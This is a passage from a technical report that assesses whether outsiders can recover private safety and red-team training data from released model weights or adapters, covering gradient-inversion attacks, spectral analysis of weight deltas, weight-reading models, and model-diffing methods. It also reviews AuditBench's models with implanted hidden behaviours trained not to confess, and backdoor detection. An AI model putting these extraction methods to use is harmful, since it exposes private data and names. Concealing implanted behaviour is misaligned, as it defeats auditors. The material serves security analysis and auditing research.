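For text, the number of steps matters less than the number of tokens. The vectors that enter a model's first attention layer come from the embedding table, which fine-tuning usually leaves frozen, so each step's update, and the sum of all the updates, combines vectors from the same fixed set. In one *DAGER* experiment, GPT-2 trained on 16 film reviews for 40 steps (ten epochs in batches of four), and the attack still recovered the reviews from the total weight change with a ROUGE-1 score of 95. The score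 fell to 84 when the learning rate was five times higher, because the attack orders the tokens using the vectors that enter the second layer, and larger steps change those vectors.

A safety run with 10,000 examples of 200 tokens each has 2 million tokens, nearly 500 times Llama 3.1 8B's hidden width of 4,096. If the developer trained all the weights, the mixtures can fill the whole space, and every token in the vocabulary passes the test. In a rank-16 adapter, each matrix retains at most 16 directions, too few to contain the vectors of thousands of tokens, so even tokens that were in the training data fail.

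The count of 2 million somewhat overstates the attacker's difficulty because it includes repeats. In the first layer of a Llama model, a token has the same vector wherever it appears, so it counts only once. Ten thousand varied prompts would probably still contain more than 4,096 different tokens, but a safety patch's training set of a few hundred examples about one flaw might not. If the developer trained that patch by plain gradient descent and published it as a change to all the weights, an attacker could in principle use the test to list the words in the private prompts. The same method couldn't recover their order, because second-layer vectors differ with context and soon outnumber the dimensions. The word list alone would still reveal the topic and perhaps some names, which could be enough to show what an undisclosed flaw was.

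### Getting past the width limit

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover text when the tokens outnumber the dimensions. The attacker is an ordinary participant, not the server. In each round, every participant receives the weights before and after the update. The attacker subtracts one from the other, divides by the learning rate to get the average gradient, and removes their own contribution, which leaves the average gradient of everyone else's data.

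The attack first uses the embedding table's gradient to find which tokens occurred, then builds candidate sentences from them. At each position, it favours tokens that fit the output layer's gradient and are likely under the language model. It then computes the gradient each candidate would have produced, and accepts the candidate only if the contributions of at least three of its tokens appear in the observed gradient at a consistent scale. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences and repeats the process on the remainder, where weaker signals are easier to find.

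One test used 128 film-review sentences, totalling 2,048 tokens, and Pythia-160M, a model with a width of 768. The first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly, and seven more brought the total to 100, with no false sentences. Across their experiments, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from gradients with up to four times as many tokens as dimensions. These results count as verbatim recovery on the earlier scale of leakage, and the recovered text included names, street addresses and telephone numbers from the Enron emails.

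The success rate falls towards zero when the tokens outnumber the dimensions by much more than that, partly because the attack can separate only as many different tokens as the first feed-forward layer is wide. The attack recovered emails of up to 48 tokens completely, but recovery dropped sharply at 96 tokens, and some of the sentences it accepted there were wrong. The full method relies on each block's attention and feed-forward layers running in parallel, as they do in Pythia and GPT-J. A reduced version recovered only seven of 32 short sentences from Mistral-7B, which runs the two layers in sequence, as Llama does.

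The attack has two further requirements that make it a poor fit for safety adapters. The first is that training uses plain gradient descent. Fine-tuning usually relies on Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each weight's change by the recent size of its gradient. At the first step, this leaves little more than the sign of each number. In every mixture of "open" and "door", the fourth number equals the first minus the second. The toy mixture (2, −1, 3, 3) fits this pattern, but Adam's first step turns it into (1, −1, 1, 1), which does not. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered nothing when the server used an Adam-style update, though they warn that an attack designed for that optimiser might do better. Zhu and colleagues tested only plain gradient descent and left Adam for later work.

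The second condition is that the model must be trained to predict the text. The output layer's gradient links each token to the contexts in which it was the correct next token, and without this evidence recovery dropped from 100 sentences to zero. If a developer masks the prompts, the model is not trained to predict them, so the evidence exists only for the replies. In its present form, the attack could therefore recover refusals but probably not the red-team prompts that led to them. This is an inference from how the attack works, since Shrikanth and colleagues did not test masked prompts. Masking does not weaken the *DAGER* token test in this way.

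### What a series of checkpoints adds

The participant in this attack has two consecutive versions of the weights. A developer who publishes a series of checkpoints gives everyone similar information, and the risk depends on how much training separates each checkpoint from the next.

Suppose the 10,000-example run uses batches of 32, or 6,400 tokens per step. The new attack has worked with up to four times as many tokens between checkpoints as the model's width, which is 16,384 tokens for a width of 4,096. The checkpoints would therefore have to be at most two steps apart, or ten with batches of eight. An epoch at batch size 32 takes 313 steps, so even ten evenly spaced checkpoints per epoch would be too far apart. Public series such as the five versions of OLMo 2 are even safer from this kind of attack, because a whole training stage separates each version from the next.

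For LoRA adapters, a dense series of versions has less protection than a single file. Subtracting neighbouring versions of A cancels the unknown A₀. For a rank-16 adapter, each pair also provides up to 16 new mixtures, and in the first layer these all mix the same token vectors. If a dataset contained 1,000 different tokens, 63 pairs could supply enough mixtures for the token test. This is also a derivation, and it assumes plain gradient descent and mixtures that are different enough.

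Publishing the optimiser's state would be worse. Training software often saves it beside the weights so that an interrupted run can resume, and a developer who uploads the whole folder may include it by accident. Adam's state contains a running average of recent gradients, which with the usual setting follows

mₜ = 0.9 mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 gₜ

where gₜ is the gradient at step t. Anyone with the state from two consecutive steps can solve this for the exact gradient, and Adam's rescaling no longer protects it. A single saved state is less revealing, but the last ten steps still account for about 65% of the average. At 6,400 tokens a step, those ten steps contain 64,000 tokens, which is too many for the known attacks. A small patch trained in batches of two or three short examples could fall within their range.

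### Reconstruction from the final weights alone

Some attacks on small networks need no starting weights at all. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, rely on a theorem about networks that sort inputs into two classes. If such a network trains for long enough after it has classified every example correctly, its weights θ approach, up to an overall scale, a solution of

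θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is its label (1 or −1), Φ is the network's output, ∇Φ is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, and λᵢ is a nonnegative coefficient. The weights θ are a weighted sum of gradients from the training examples. The attacker knows θ and searches for images and coefficients that satisfy the equation. A large network has more weights than its training images have pixels, so there are more equations than unknowns.

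Haim and colleagues recovered many recognisable training images, including dozens of close matches, from networks trained on 500 images. The training conditions were extreme: they trained each network on all its images at every step for a million epochs, until the loss was below 0.000001. The method also recovers only the examples closest to the boundary between the classes, because λᵢ is zero for all others. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more classes and other losses, but still used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels.

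Even in this setting, it is unclear why the attack finds the right images. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) calls the theoretical basis incomplete and asks why solving the equation should recover the true data. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) points out that the attacker does not know how many training examples there were. The true training set solves the equation, but the attacker can't tell from the equation alone whether a solution is the true set.

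A safety-tuned language model meets almost none of the conditions. The theorem excludes skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, but every standard transformer has them. Fine-tuning normally lasts a few epochs, not a million. The final weights also come mostly from the base model's earlier training, so even if the equation held, the safety examples would be a tiny part of the sum.

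This search, like gradient matching, is hard for text because words, unlike pixels, can't change a little at a time. Rounding the result to real words introduces errors, and each wrong word changes the vectors of every token after it. Trying every possible text is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 200 tokens. The *DAGER* attack avoids this by testing one token at a time, but the equation can't be used that way because it holds only for the complete set of examples. It is much easier to check texts the attacker already has, for instance by choosing public ones whose gradients match the delta, than to reconstruct unknown ones.

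An attacker who already has most of the training data is in a stronger position. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) studies an attacker who has the released weights, knows the training algorithm and every training example except one, and tries to reconstruct the missing example. It considers both attackers who know the random choices made in training, which for a LoRA adapter would include A₀, and attackers who don't. When a developer adds a few private red-team prompts to a public safety dataset, an outsider is closer to this position because they can get most of the training data. They could train their own adapter on the public data and study how the released one differs, although several unknown prompts would be harder to separate than one.

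## What the weights show without running the model

Reconstructing individual examples from a finished delta fails at the scale of a real safety run, but the delta may still reveal general facts about the data, such as the training's purpose and the number and kinds of examples. Researchers look for these facts by breaking the delta into simpler parts and comparing those parts with the parts of adapters whose training data they know.

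### Splitting a delta into directions

Singular value decomposition, or SVD, rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts, from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called a singular value. When a token's vector enters the layer, the part adds a vector along u to the output, scaled by σ times the token vector's component along v. If the token's vector is at right angles to every v, the delta doesn't change the layer's output.

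A toy delta with rows (3, −0.8) and (4, 0.6) is the sum of two parts. The first has input direction (1, 0), output direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength, or singular value, 5. The second has input direction (0, 1), output direction (−0.8, 0.6) and strength 1. The input (2, 0) shifts the output by (6, 8), a distance of 10, while the equally long input (0, 2) shifts it by only 2. The delta has rank 2, but its first part is five times as strong as its second. Its stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares, is therefore only 26/25, or 1.04.

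SVD also removes an ambiguity in adapter files. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) points out that infinitely many pairs of thin matrices B and A have the same product, so two files can look unrelated yet change the model identically. The SVD of the product is the same for all of them, apart from arbitrary signs and tied singular values. But SVD can't remove the random starting values A₀, which remain mixed into the input directions. The output directions are built from the columns of B, so they should be a cleaner record of training.

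### Telling one training objective from another

The experiment closest to private safety data is in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026). Paul trained 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mostly on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which human raters chose between two answers. The dataset has separate sets for helpfulness and harmlessness.

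| Number of adapters | How Paul made them |
|---|---|
| 10 ("healthy") | Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers |
| 8 | DPO with the harmlessness preferences inverted, so that training favoured the harmful answer |
| 6 | DPO with the helpfulness preferences inverted |
| 10 | No training: Paul computed a direction linked to weaker refusals or to flattery and wrote it into the adapter |
| 4 | Left over from a pilot |

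For every layer, Paul recorded the size of the delta, how evenly its singular values were spread, and how closely its leading output directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. Paul then trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on 70% of the adapters and tested it on the rest. Its score, the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random adapter of one kind above a random adapter of another. The classifier scored a perfect 1.00 on every pair of categories, where chance is 0.5.

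Most of those pairs provide little evidence about data. The healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and the inverted ones from DPO, so the classifier may only have detected the training method. The two DPO groups are more informative because they had identical settings and differed only in which set of preferences Paul inverted. Comparing them also gave an AUC of 1.00, but with only five test adapters, which is too few for a precise estimate. When Paul used only the value matrices of the attention layers, the AUC was 0.83 with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 1.00.

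The classifier may also have recognised two particular datasets rather than two objectives. Each DPO run used 200 examples and the same random seed, and the runs within a group differed mainly in the number of training steps, from 50 to 2,000. The test adapters were therefore probably trained on the same examples as the adapters the classifier had learned from.

Paul also tested whether the weights predict behaviour. On 330 harmful instructions, the adapters with inverted harmlessness preferences complied 26.6% of the time on average, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and the compliance rate was 0.72 (1 would mean the same order). Nearly all of this correlation came from the gap between the groups. Healthy adapters scored around 0.001 and DPO adapters around 0.999, so the score separated the two groups but didn't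 show how harmful an individual adapter was.

The classifier failed completely on the adapters that Paul had built without training, rating every one of them healthier than every DPO adapter (an AUC of 0.00). Those adapters also produced incoherent text, so the failure may come from a flaw in how they were built rather than from a general difference between methods. Either way, Paul recommends calibrating the classifier separately for each training method.

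To copy this, an outsider would need a list of possible objectives and, for each one, a set of reference adapters trained on the same base model by the same method. They could then say which objective on the list best fits the released adapter. For a safety adapter, the answer would usually match the release notes.

### Directions in widely used chat models

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) work without reference adapters. They claim that the leading output directions of a delta correspond to behaviours the model acquired in fine-tuning, and they take the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer.

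They first tested this on models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that switches off refusals. As a model processed a prompt, they checked whether its internal state lined up with any of these directions more strongly or more weakly than it did in ordinary chats. In eight of nine groups of models, this flagged at least 93% of replies to prompts that contained the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, which they attribute to trigger words common in the ordinary chats. The false alarm rate stayed below 1%. On three models whose developers had tried to erase knowledge of a topic, the method flagged between 36% and 95% of replies about that topic.

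Each direction is a list of thousands of numbers computed from the weights alone, and finding out what it represents requires running the model on text. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chat transcripts through each of three general-purpose chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they picked the ten transcripts that aligned with it most and the ten that aligned least. GPT-5.1 then described what these had in common in at most ten words.

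The descriptions of 5.5% of Llama's directions, 5.4% of Qwen's and 1.6% of OLMo's mention refusals. One reads "Safety-policy refusals followed by generic helpful pivots". Others, under 1% in each model, mention jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. This is some of the best evidence on broad post-training, and it shows that traces of safety training remain visible among the effects of other training. But the outsider supplied every transcript behind the descriptions, so the method can't produce a prompt that the outsider doesn't already have, and it misses any behaviour that the transcripts don't trigger.

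The number of directions is also a poor guide to the amount of data. Zhong and Raghunathan could check this for OLMo because its training data is public. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples they sampled but matched no directions, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and matched three. They suggest that data can be present without changing the model's behaviour much. Llama's 5.5% therefore doesn't mean that 5.5% of its fine-tuning data was about refusals.

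### Dataset size and mixture

*Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many images were used to train an adapter for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Using only singular values, the method compares each layer of the unknown adapter with the same layer in reference adapters of known dataset size. It finds the closest match for each layer, then takes the most common dataset size among the matches.

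| Possible numbers of images | Correct answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 69% | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 86% | 1.5 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 92% | 42 images |

The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks because the method chooses from a list, and telling 500 images from 1,000 is easier than telling 700 from 800. The references in the main tests came from 15 image collections and used the same base model and training recipe as the target. Their images did not have to show the same subjects as the target's, and in the middle range a single collection was enough for about 80% accuracy.

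Salama and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting. A model fits a small dataset faster, which leaves a larger delta. In Paul's adapters, though, the delta also grew with the number of training steps when the dataset size was fixed. An outsider who doesn't know how long a developer trained could therefore mistake a long run for a small dataset. The experiments stop at 1,000 images, and language adapters may behave differently.

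*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the percentage of a fine-tuning dataset that belongs to each category of text. It uses the straight line between the base weights and the fine-tuned weights, as Zhu and colleagues did to reconstruct images. At each of 15 evenly spaced points on the line, it computes the gradient for 2,500 sample texts of known category and measures how far a training step on each text would move the weights towards the fine-tuned model. Texts from categories that were common in the real training data should move the weights further in that direction. A small network, trained on models with known mixtures, converts these measurements into percentages.

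Huang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, two small, old language models, on sets of 5,000 examples with three to ten categories. The table gives the average error for each category's share, in percentage points.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Counting texts that appear to be training members | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| WARP | 4.6 | 10.4 |

A 10-point error is large. If 30% of a dataset were harmful prompts, a typical estimate would be 20% or 40%. Surprisingly, real checkpoints saved during training gave worse estimates than points on the straight line, perhaps because the real path is noisier. Having a series of checkpoints helps with some gradient attacks, but it didn't help here.

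WARP assumes that the outsider already knows the categories and has samples from the same sources as the private data. Someone studying a red-team dataset would have to substitute public harmful prompts and hope they were similar enough. Computing the gradients also requires running the models. The categories in the experiment were labels from classification datasets, such as the sentiment of a review, so the models may have been trained to output them. In a safety dataset with stock refusals, the target response doesn't distinguish a phishing request from a malware request, so the mixture of harms could be much harder to recover.

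### Subjects and attributes

Han and colleagues tried to read more specific properties by training a small transformer to predict, from an adapter's SVD, which attributes had defined its training data. On unseen adapters for an image generator, it reached an AUC of 0.90 for facial features and 0.74 for the traits of bird species. For Llama-3.2-3B adapters fine-tuned on text with particular emotions, it reached 0.61, not far above chance. The text result is more relevant to this report, and it suggests that good results on images may not transfer to private prompts. The same approach predicted a text adapter's accuracy on a school science test to within about a third of a percentage point, so the weights do contain readable information about performance.

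*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the prompt that best reveals what an uploader trained an image adapter to draw. The search doesn't need a list of attributes. It scores candidate prompts by how well their vectors match the adapter's leading input directions, changes the better ones and repeats. It runs the image generator only on the shortlist, to confirm the results.

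This takes little compute because an image generator passes the prompt's vectors directly to many of the adapted layers. In a language model, the vectors that enter every layer after the first depend on the layers below, so scoring a prompt would require running at least the base model. Image adapters also tend to teach one subject that recurs in every training picture. A safety patch is the nearest equivalent in text. An outsider could in principle search for requests that match a patch's input directions, but would find requests of the right kind, possibly none of them from the training set.

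### Language models that read weights

Each method above answers a fixed kind of question, but a language model that could read weights might answer open ones, such as "What did this adapter learn?" In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fed a language model the raw weights of transformers with only about 2,000 parameters, row by row, and trained it to answer questions about harmless defects such as dead neurons. The model then detected backdoors, which it had never seen in training, with an AUC of 0.81 across four types of attack. A fixed statistical test did better on one type, at 0.93, but fell to 0.45 on another. Kabra and colleagues expect the method to need too much compute for transformers beyond a few million parameters.

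*LoRAcles* describes a way to reach full-sized models by feeding the reader singular directions in place of raw weights. The training has three steps:

1. Take small sets of documents from ordinary pre-training text and train a separate LoRA adapter on each set.
2. Compute the SVD of every adapter and keep the strongest directions.
3. Give these directions to a language model as if they were tokens, and train it to answer questions about the documents behind them.

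The documents supply the questions and answers, so nobody has to label adapters by hand. The project trained readers for Qwen-3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, and their performance kept improving as the number of training adapters rose to 100,000.

According to its model card, the version of *LoRAcle* for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder uses 16 directions for each of seven types of matrix in each of 48 layers, or 5,376 vectors for one adapter. Each vector has as many entries as the model's own token vectors, so the reader model can add them to its internal state near the start of its computation. Only a reader built on the same base model can interpret them.

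A test on 181 unseen adapters shows that the reader uses the weights rather than guessing from the question alone. Its average loss on the correct answers was 1.80 with the right adapter's directions, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with a different adapter's directions. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025), the fine-tuned model itself describes what changed, but this requires running the model.

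### How well LoRAcles do on hidden behaviours

The main test for these readers is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models built to compare methods for finding hidden behaviours. Each model has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it and half from 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess. They built the set on Llama 3.3 70B and also released versions on Qwen 3 14B.

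In the original experiments, an AI agent chatted with each model, made ten guesses, and succeeded if one of them matched the hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool. Investigators with access to the model's activations did no better.

*LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench. Figures for individual readers come from model cards on Hugging Face. *blessed_run_2* (ceselder, 2026) describes the strongest of these readers, and *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, also by ceselder, describes one that accepts adapters of different ranks. A third card, *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, compares readers trained on different numbers of adapters.

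| Reader | At least one answer correct | Average share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| blessed_run_2 | 78.6% | 56.0% |
| Dynamic-rank LoRAcle | 48.2% | 13.1% |
| Scaling test, 25,000 adapters | 30.4% | 9.8% |
| Scaling test, 2,500 adapters | 14.3% | 4.8% |

The second column matters more to an outsider, who may get six different answers and have no way to tell which is right. Even the strongest reader was wrong in 44% of its answers. ceselder also warns that comparing answers with loose paraphrases of the hidden behaviours inflates scores by 1.3 to 2.5 times. The readers in the table work on the Qwen models, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the chatting agent's.

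A correct answer on AuditBench is a short description of a behaviour, which is at the lowest level on the earlier scale of leakage, the objective or topic. Some of AuditBench's training data is much closer to private red-team data. To train the models not to confess, Sheshadri and colleagues collected red-team transcripts in which a model had confessed, then used another model to rewrite the replies. But the benchmark only scores whether an answer identifies the implanted behaviour, so it does not measure whether a LoRAcle could describe the attacks in those transcripts.

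Readers can recover more than a topic in some cases. The *LoRAcle* card says its reader reliably finds the subject, facts and style of an adapter's documents, but may attach the wrong name to an event. That is close to paraphrase, but no name or number in the output can be trusted. The documents were also the adapter's training targets. In safety training with masked prompts, the targets are the refusals, so a reader that had learned to describe targets might report only that the adapter refuses harmful requests.

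The AuditBench scores somewhat support this worry. The *blessed_run_2* card groups its results by how the models learned their behaviour. The reader scored 71% and 50% on the two groups trained on documents, and 57% and 43% on the two trained on conversations, where only the assistant's turns were targets. The difference could also be because the documents state the behaviour outright, while the conversations only show it. Red-team data resembles the conversations in both respects.

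### Narrow adapters and broad safety runs

*LoRAcles* reports that its readers, besides giving wrong answers, find only the most salient changes, which restricts their use beyond narrow fine-tuning. The geometry of the deltas helps explain why. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* found that most matrices in an AuditBench adapter had a stable rank between 1 and 2, because training on one main behaviour had concentrated the change in one or two directions. An adapter that taught a model to exploit 52 different biases in its grader had much higher stable ranks. When the investigators kept only the strongest direction in each matrix and questioned the resulting model, they found none of the 52 biases, and when they kept three directions, they found three biases.

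Safety data alone doesn't guarantee a concentrated delta, since Xue and Mirzasoleiman found high stable ranks after full fine-tuning. Part of that spread may come from the method, because full fine-tuning tends to produce less concentrated changes than LoRA. A low-rank adapter may therefore be easier to analyze from its weights than a full checkpoint, even if both were trained on the same prompts.

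The prospects are even worse for a general chat model. Safety prompts were only a small part of the data for Olmo 3 Think, so the most noticeable changes in its delta probably concern reasoning and style. Zhong and Raghunathan could still find directions related to refusals in comparable models, but an outsider gains almost nothing by learning that a chat model had refusal training. To learn about a particular red-team campaign, an outsider would have to isolate its effect, which is a small part of the change produced by a small part of the data.

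The adapter trained on 10,000 phishing prompts is much more like the cases where weight reading works. A LoRAcle built for its base model would have a fair chance of identifying the subject as scams or phishing, especially if the refusals mention it. With reference adapters and the right training settings, an outsider might also estimate the rough dataset size and the proportion of harmless prompts, although nobody has shown either for safety adapters. These results would be at the second level of the scale. None of these studies recovered a private prompt from weights alone, verbatim or in paraphrase, or determined whether a given prompt was in the training set.

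When the topic of a safety patch is itself the secret, the first level is enough to reveal it. Wrong answers also matter less, because an attacker can test each of a LoRAcle's six guesses on an unpatched copy of the model.

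## What appears when the adapted model is compared with its base

An outsider with an adapter and its base model can study the weights, but can also run the base model with and without the adapter on the same text and compare the results, which researchers call model diffing. The comparison can cover activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, or just the predictions for the next word. Comparing predictions has recovered exact names and numbers from training data, which the methods that use only the weights could not do reliably. But most of the models in these experiments were research models altered on purpose, and researchers disagree about how much they resemble a safety adapter.

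### Reading the average change in activations

Fine-tuning on one subject can change how a model processes text on every other subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used this effect to work out what a model had learned. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each.
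2. At each of the five positions, subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all the texts. Effects specific to one text mostly cancel, leaving a shift that is present whatever the model reads.
3. Translate this shift into words. One way is to give the model a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "hello → hello", "?"), replace its activations at the question mark with the shift, and see which words it predicts next. A simpler way, the logit lens, passes the shift straight through the model's output layer.
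4. Add the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests. The strength should be as high as possible without making the text incoherent.

For a model that had learned false advice about baking cakes, the third step produced words such as "culinary" and "masterful". In the fourth step, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced the heading "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

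Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 altered models, built from seven base models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

| Number of models | What the training taught |
|---|---|
| 20 | One of five sets of false facts, through synthetic documents |
| 6 | Bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or money |
| 6 | A guessing game with a secret word |
| 1 | A love of cats, through lists of numbers |

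An AI agent received the words and the steered answers and had to describe each model's training. It could also send a few prompts to both models. A separate model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Found the broad objective (grade 2 or more) | Found details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results only | 82% | 24% |
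| 50 prompts, no lens results | 39% | 1% |

With the lens, the agent was more than twice as good at finding the broad objective as with prompting alone. Minder and colleagues report that it was over 30 times better at finding details, but that ratio is so large mainly because prompting alone almost never found them. Even with the lens, the agent missed the details of 70% of the models. The standard for details was also fairly low. For the false-fact models, the agent could earn a grade of 4 by stating about a quarter of the facts in general terms, or a tenth exactly.

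The cat model shows that an outsider can learn a model's objective without learning anything about its training data. The training examples were lists of numbers, yet the lens produced words such as "cat" and "kitty", and the agent received the top score for describing the model's preference. Similarly, an outsider might find that an adapter makes a model refuse phishing requests and still not know what the private prompts were.

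An outsider may not need the exact model that was fine-tuned to use the lens. When Minder and colleagues compared false-fact models with the pretrained model from before chat training, instead of the chat model they had fine-tuned, the lens worked about as well. It also worked on both LoRA adapters and fully fine-tuned models, with a slightly stronger trace after full fine-tuning.

They attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the shift in the fine-tuned models' activations with the base model's values. The loss on the training documents rose, so the shift had been lowering it there. On ordinary text, the loss fell for two of the three models, so the shift had been raising it. The result for the third was unclear because its activations had changed so much overall.

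### Amplifying the difference in predictions

The lens usually reveals just a topic. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) recover more specific content with Contrastive Decoding Diffing, which needs only the two models' next-token probabilities.

The method leaves out the chat template, the markers that tell a model whose turn it is, so the model continues a text instead of answering a user. It also starts from openings that suggest no subject: an empty string, "The", "In", "A" and "It". The base model has no strong expectation of what follows them, so even a mild preference from fine-tuning can decide the subject. It then chooses each token x using both models:

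log p(x) = (1 + β) log p_tuned(x) − β log p_base(x) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how strongly the method amplifies the difference. At β = 0, the text comes from the fine-tuned model alone. At β = 1, the default, each token's score is the square of its probability in the fine-tuned model, divided by its probability in the base model.

Dividing by a tiny probability can give a nonsensical token a very high score. The method therefore has a plausibility cut-off, which excludes any token whose probability in the fine-tuned model is less than α (0.1 by default) times that of the most likely token.

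Suppose an adapter has learned to predict the full text of phishing emails, and the opening is "The". The probabilities below are invented, and every word not in the table falls below the cut-off.

| Next word | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Score at β = 1 | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 22% |
| city | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 4% |
| invoice | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 74% |
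| gargoyle | 0.000001 | 0.002 | 4.00 | 0 (excluded) |

The most likely word in the fine-tuned model is "first", with a probability of 0.30, so the cut-off is a tenth of that, 0.03. "Gargoyle" has the highest score, but its probability is below the cut-off. Amplification raises the share of samples containing "invoice" from 10% in ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model to 74%. The method then adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the calculation, so a text that begins with an invoice is likely to continue as a phishing email.

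### How much the amplified text reveals

Brzozowski and colleagues tested the method on the LoRA adapters that Minder and colleagues had used for their false-fact models. These covered five sets of facts and four base models, or 20 cases. For each case they generated 50 texts, ten from each opening, and had a language model summarise what the training data seemed to contain. A grader then scored the summary three times on a stricter scale than before. Identifying only the topic earned a 2, a 4 required two to four specific facts, and a 5 required at least five.

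The method averaged at least 4 in 16 of the 20 cases. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 on the same scale, little better than naming the topic. One set of documents contained a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The method recovered the drug's name, a 12–0 committee vote, a 37% reduction in functional decline and a 6.2-month gain in survival from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on these documents. The lens revealed only that the documents concerned medicine and its regulation. The new method was also faster, averaging 17 seconds for the small models, compared with 48 minutes for the lens.

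Three of the four cases that fell short involved the largest model, Qwen3-32B, which averaged 3.49 with the default settings. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that a large model spreads its probability over more words, so the cut-off excludes words it learned in fine-tuning. Removing the cut-off and raising β to 2 increased the average to 4.36. But they picked this setting from 24 combinations by comparing scores on the same sets of facts, which an outsider who doesn't know the facts can't do. An outsider could still try several settings and look for details that recur.

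Access to the base model matters more for large models. With no amplification and the default cut-off, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model still scored 3.71, compared with 1.82 for Qwen3-32B, so Gemma's ordinary samples contained many of the facts. A vendor that ships a small, narrowly trained model therefore can't rely on keeping its base model private to protect its training data.

Brzozowski and colleagues describe the recovered content as verbatim. Names and numbers were often exact, but the grader did not check whether whole sentences matched the training documents, and it did not penalize small inventions. One generated cake recipe correctly gave an oven temperature of 450°F and a quarter cup of vanilla, but it also called for a quarter cup each of vinegar and olive oil, for which the list of implanted facts gives no amounts. An outsider can't tell from one recipe which quantities came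 from the training data. Repetition helps distinguish them, and the summary of that model's output noted the temperature more than 15 times.

### The invented Dr. Elena Rodriguez

A fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, kept appearing in the generated texts, whatever their subject. She was a baking researcher, a neurologist, a software executive, a political scientist and a materials chemist. The training was not supposed to teach the model about her, but Anthropic's Claude models had written the training documents and reused her name across unrelated subjects. Brzozowski and colleagues compared how often she appeared in the documents and in the generated texts.

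| Subject of the false facts | Training documents that name her | Generated texts that name her |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Comments in computer code | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| A vote in Kansas | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Baking cakes | 0.5% | 49.0% |

The cake result shows that how often a detail repeats in generated texts can be a poor guide to how often it appears in the documents. Her name was in half of the generated texts but only one in 200 documents. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that a different version of the generator may have introduced her when the documents were rewritten, but they could not confirm this from the released files.

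Other habits of the generator also appeared in the texts. The figure 47% appeared in texts about three unrelated subjects, a Dr. Michael Chen appeared in two, and the words "unprecedented" and "groundbreaking" appeared in all five. In six of the 20 cases, the model that summarised the texts described the training data, unprompted, as synthetic or fictional. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found traces of formatting by grouping the tokens that fine-tuning tends to make more likely in the same places in ordinary text. One group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings in the synthetic documents.

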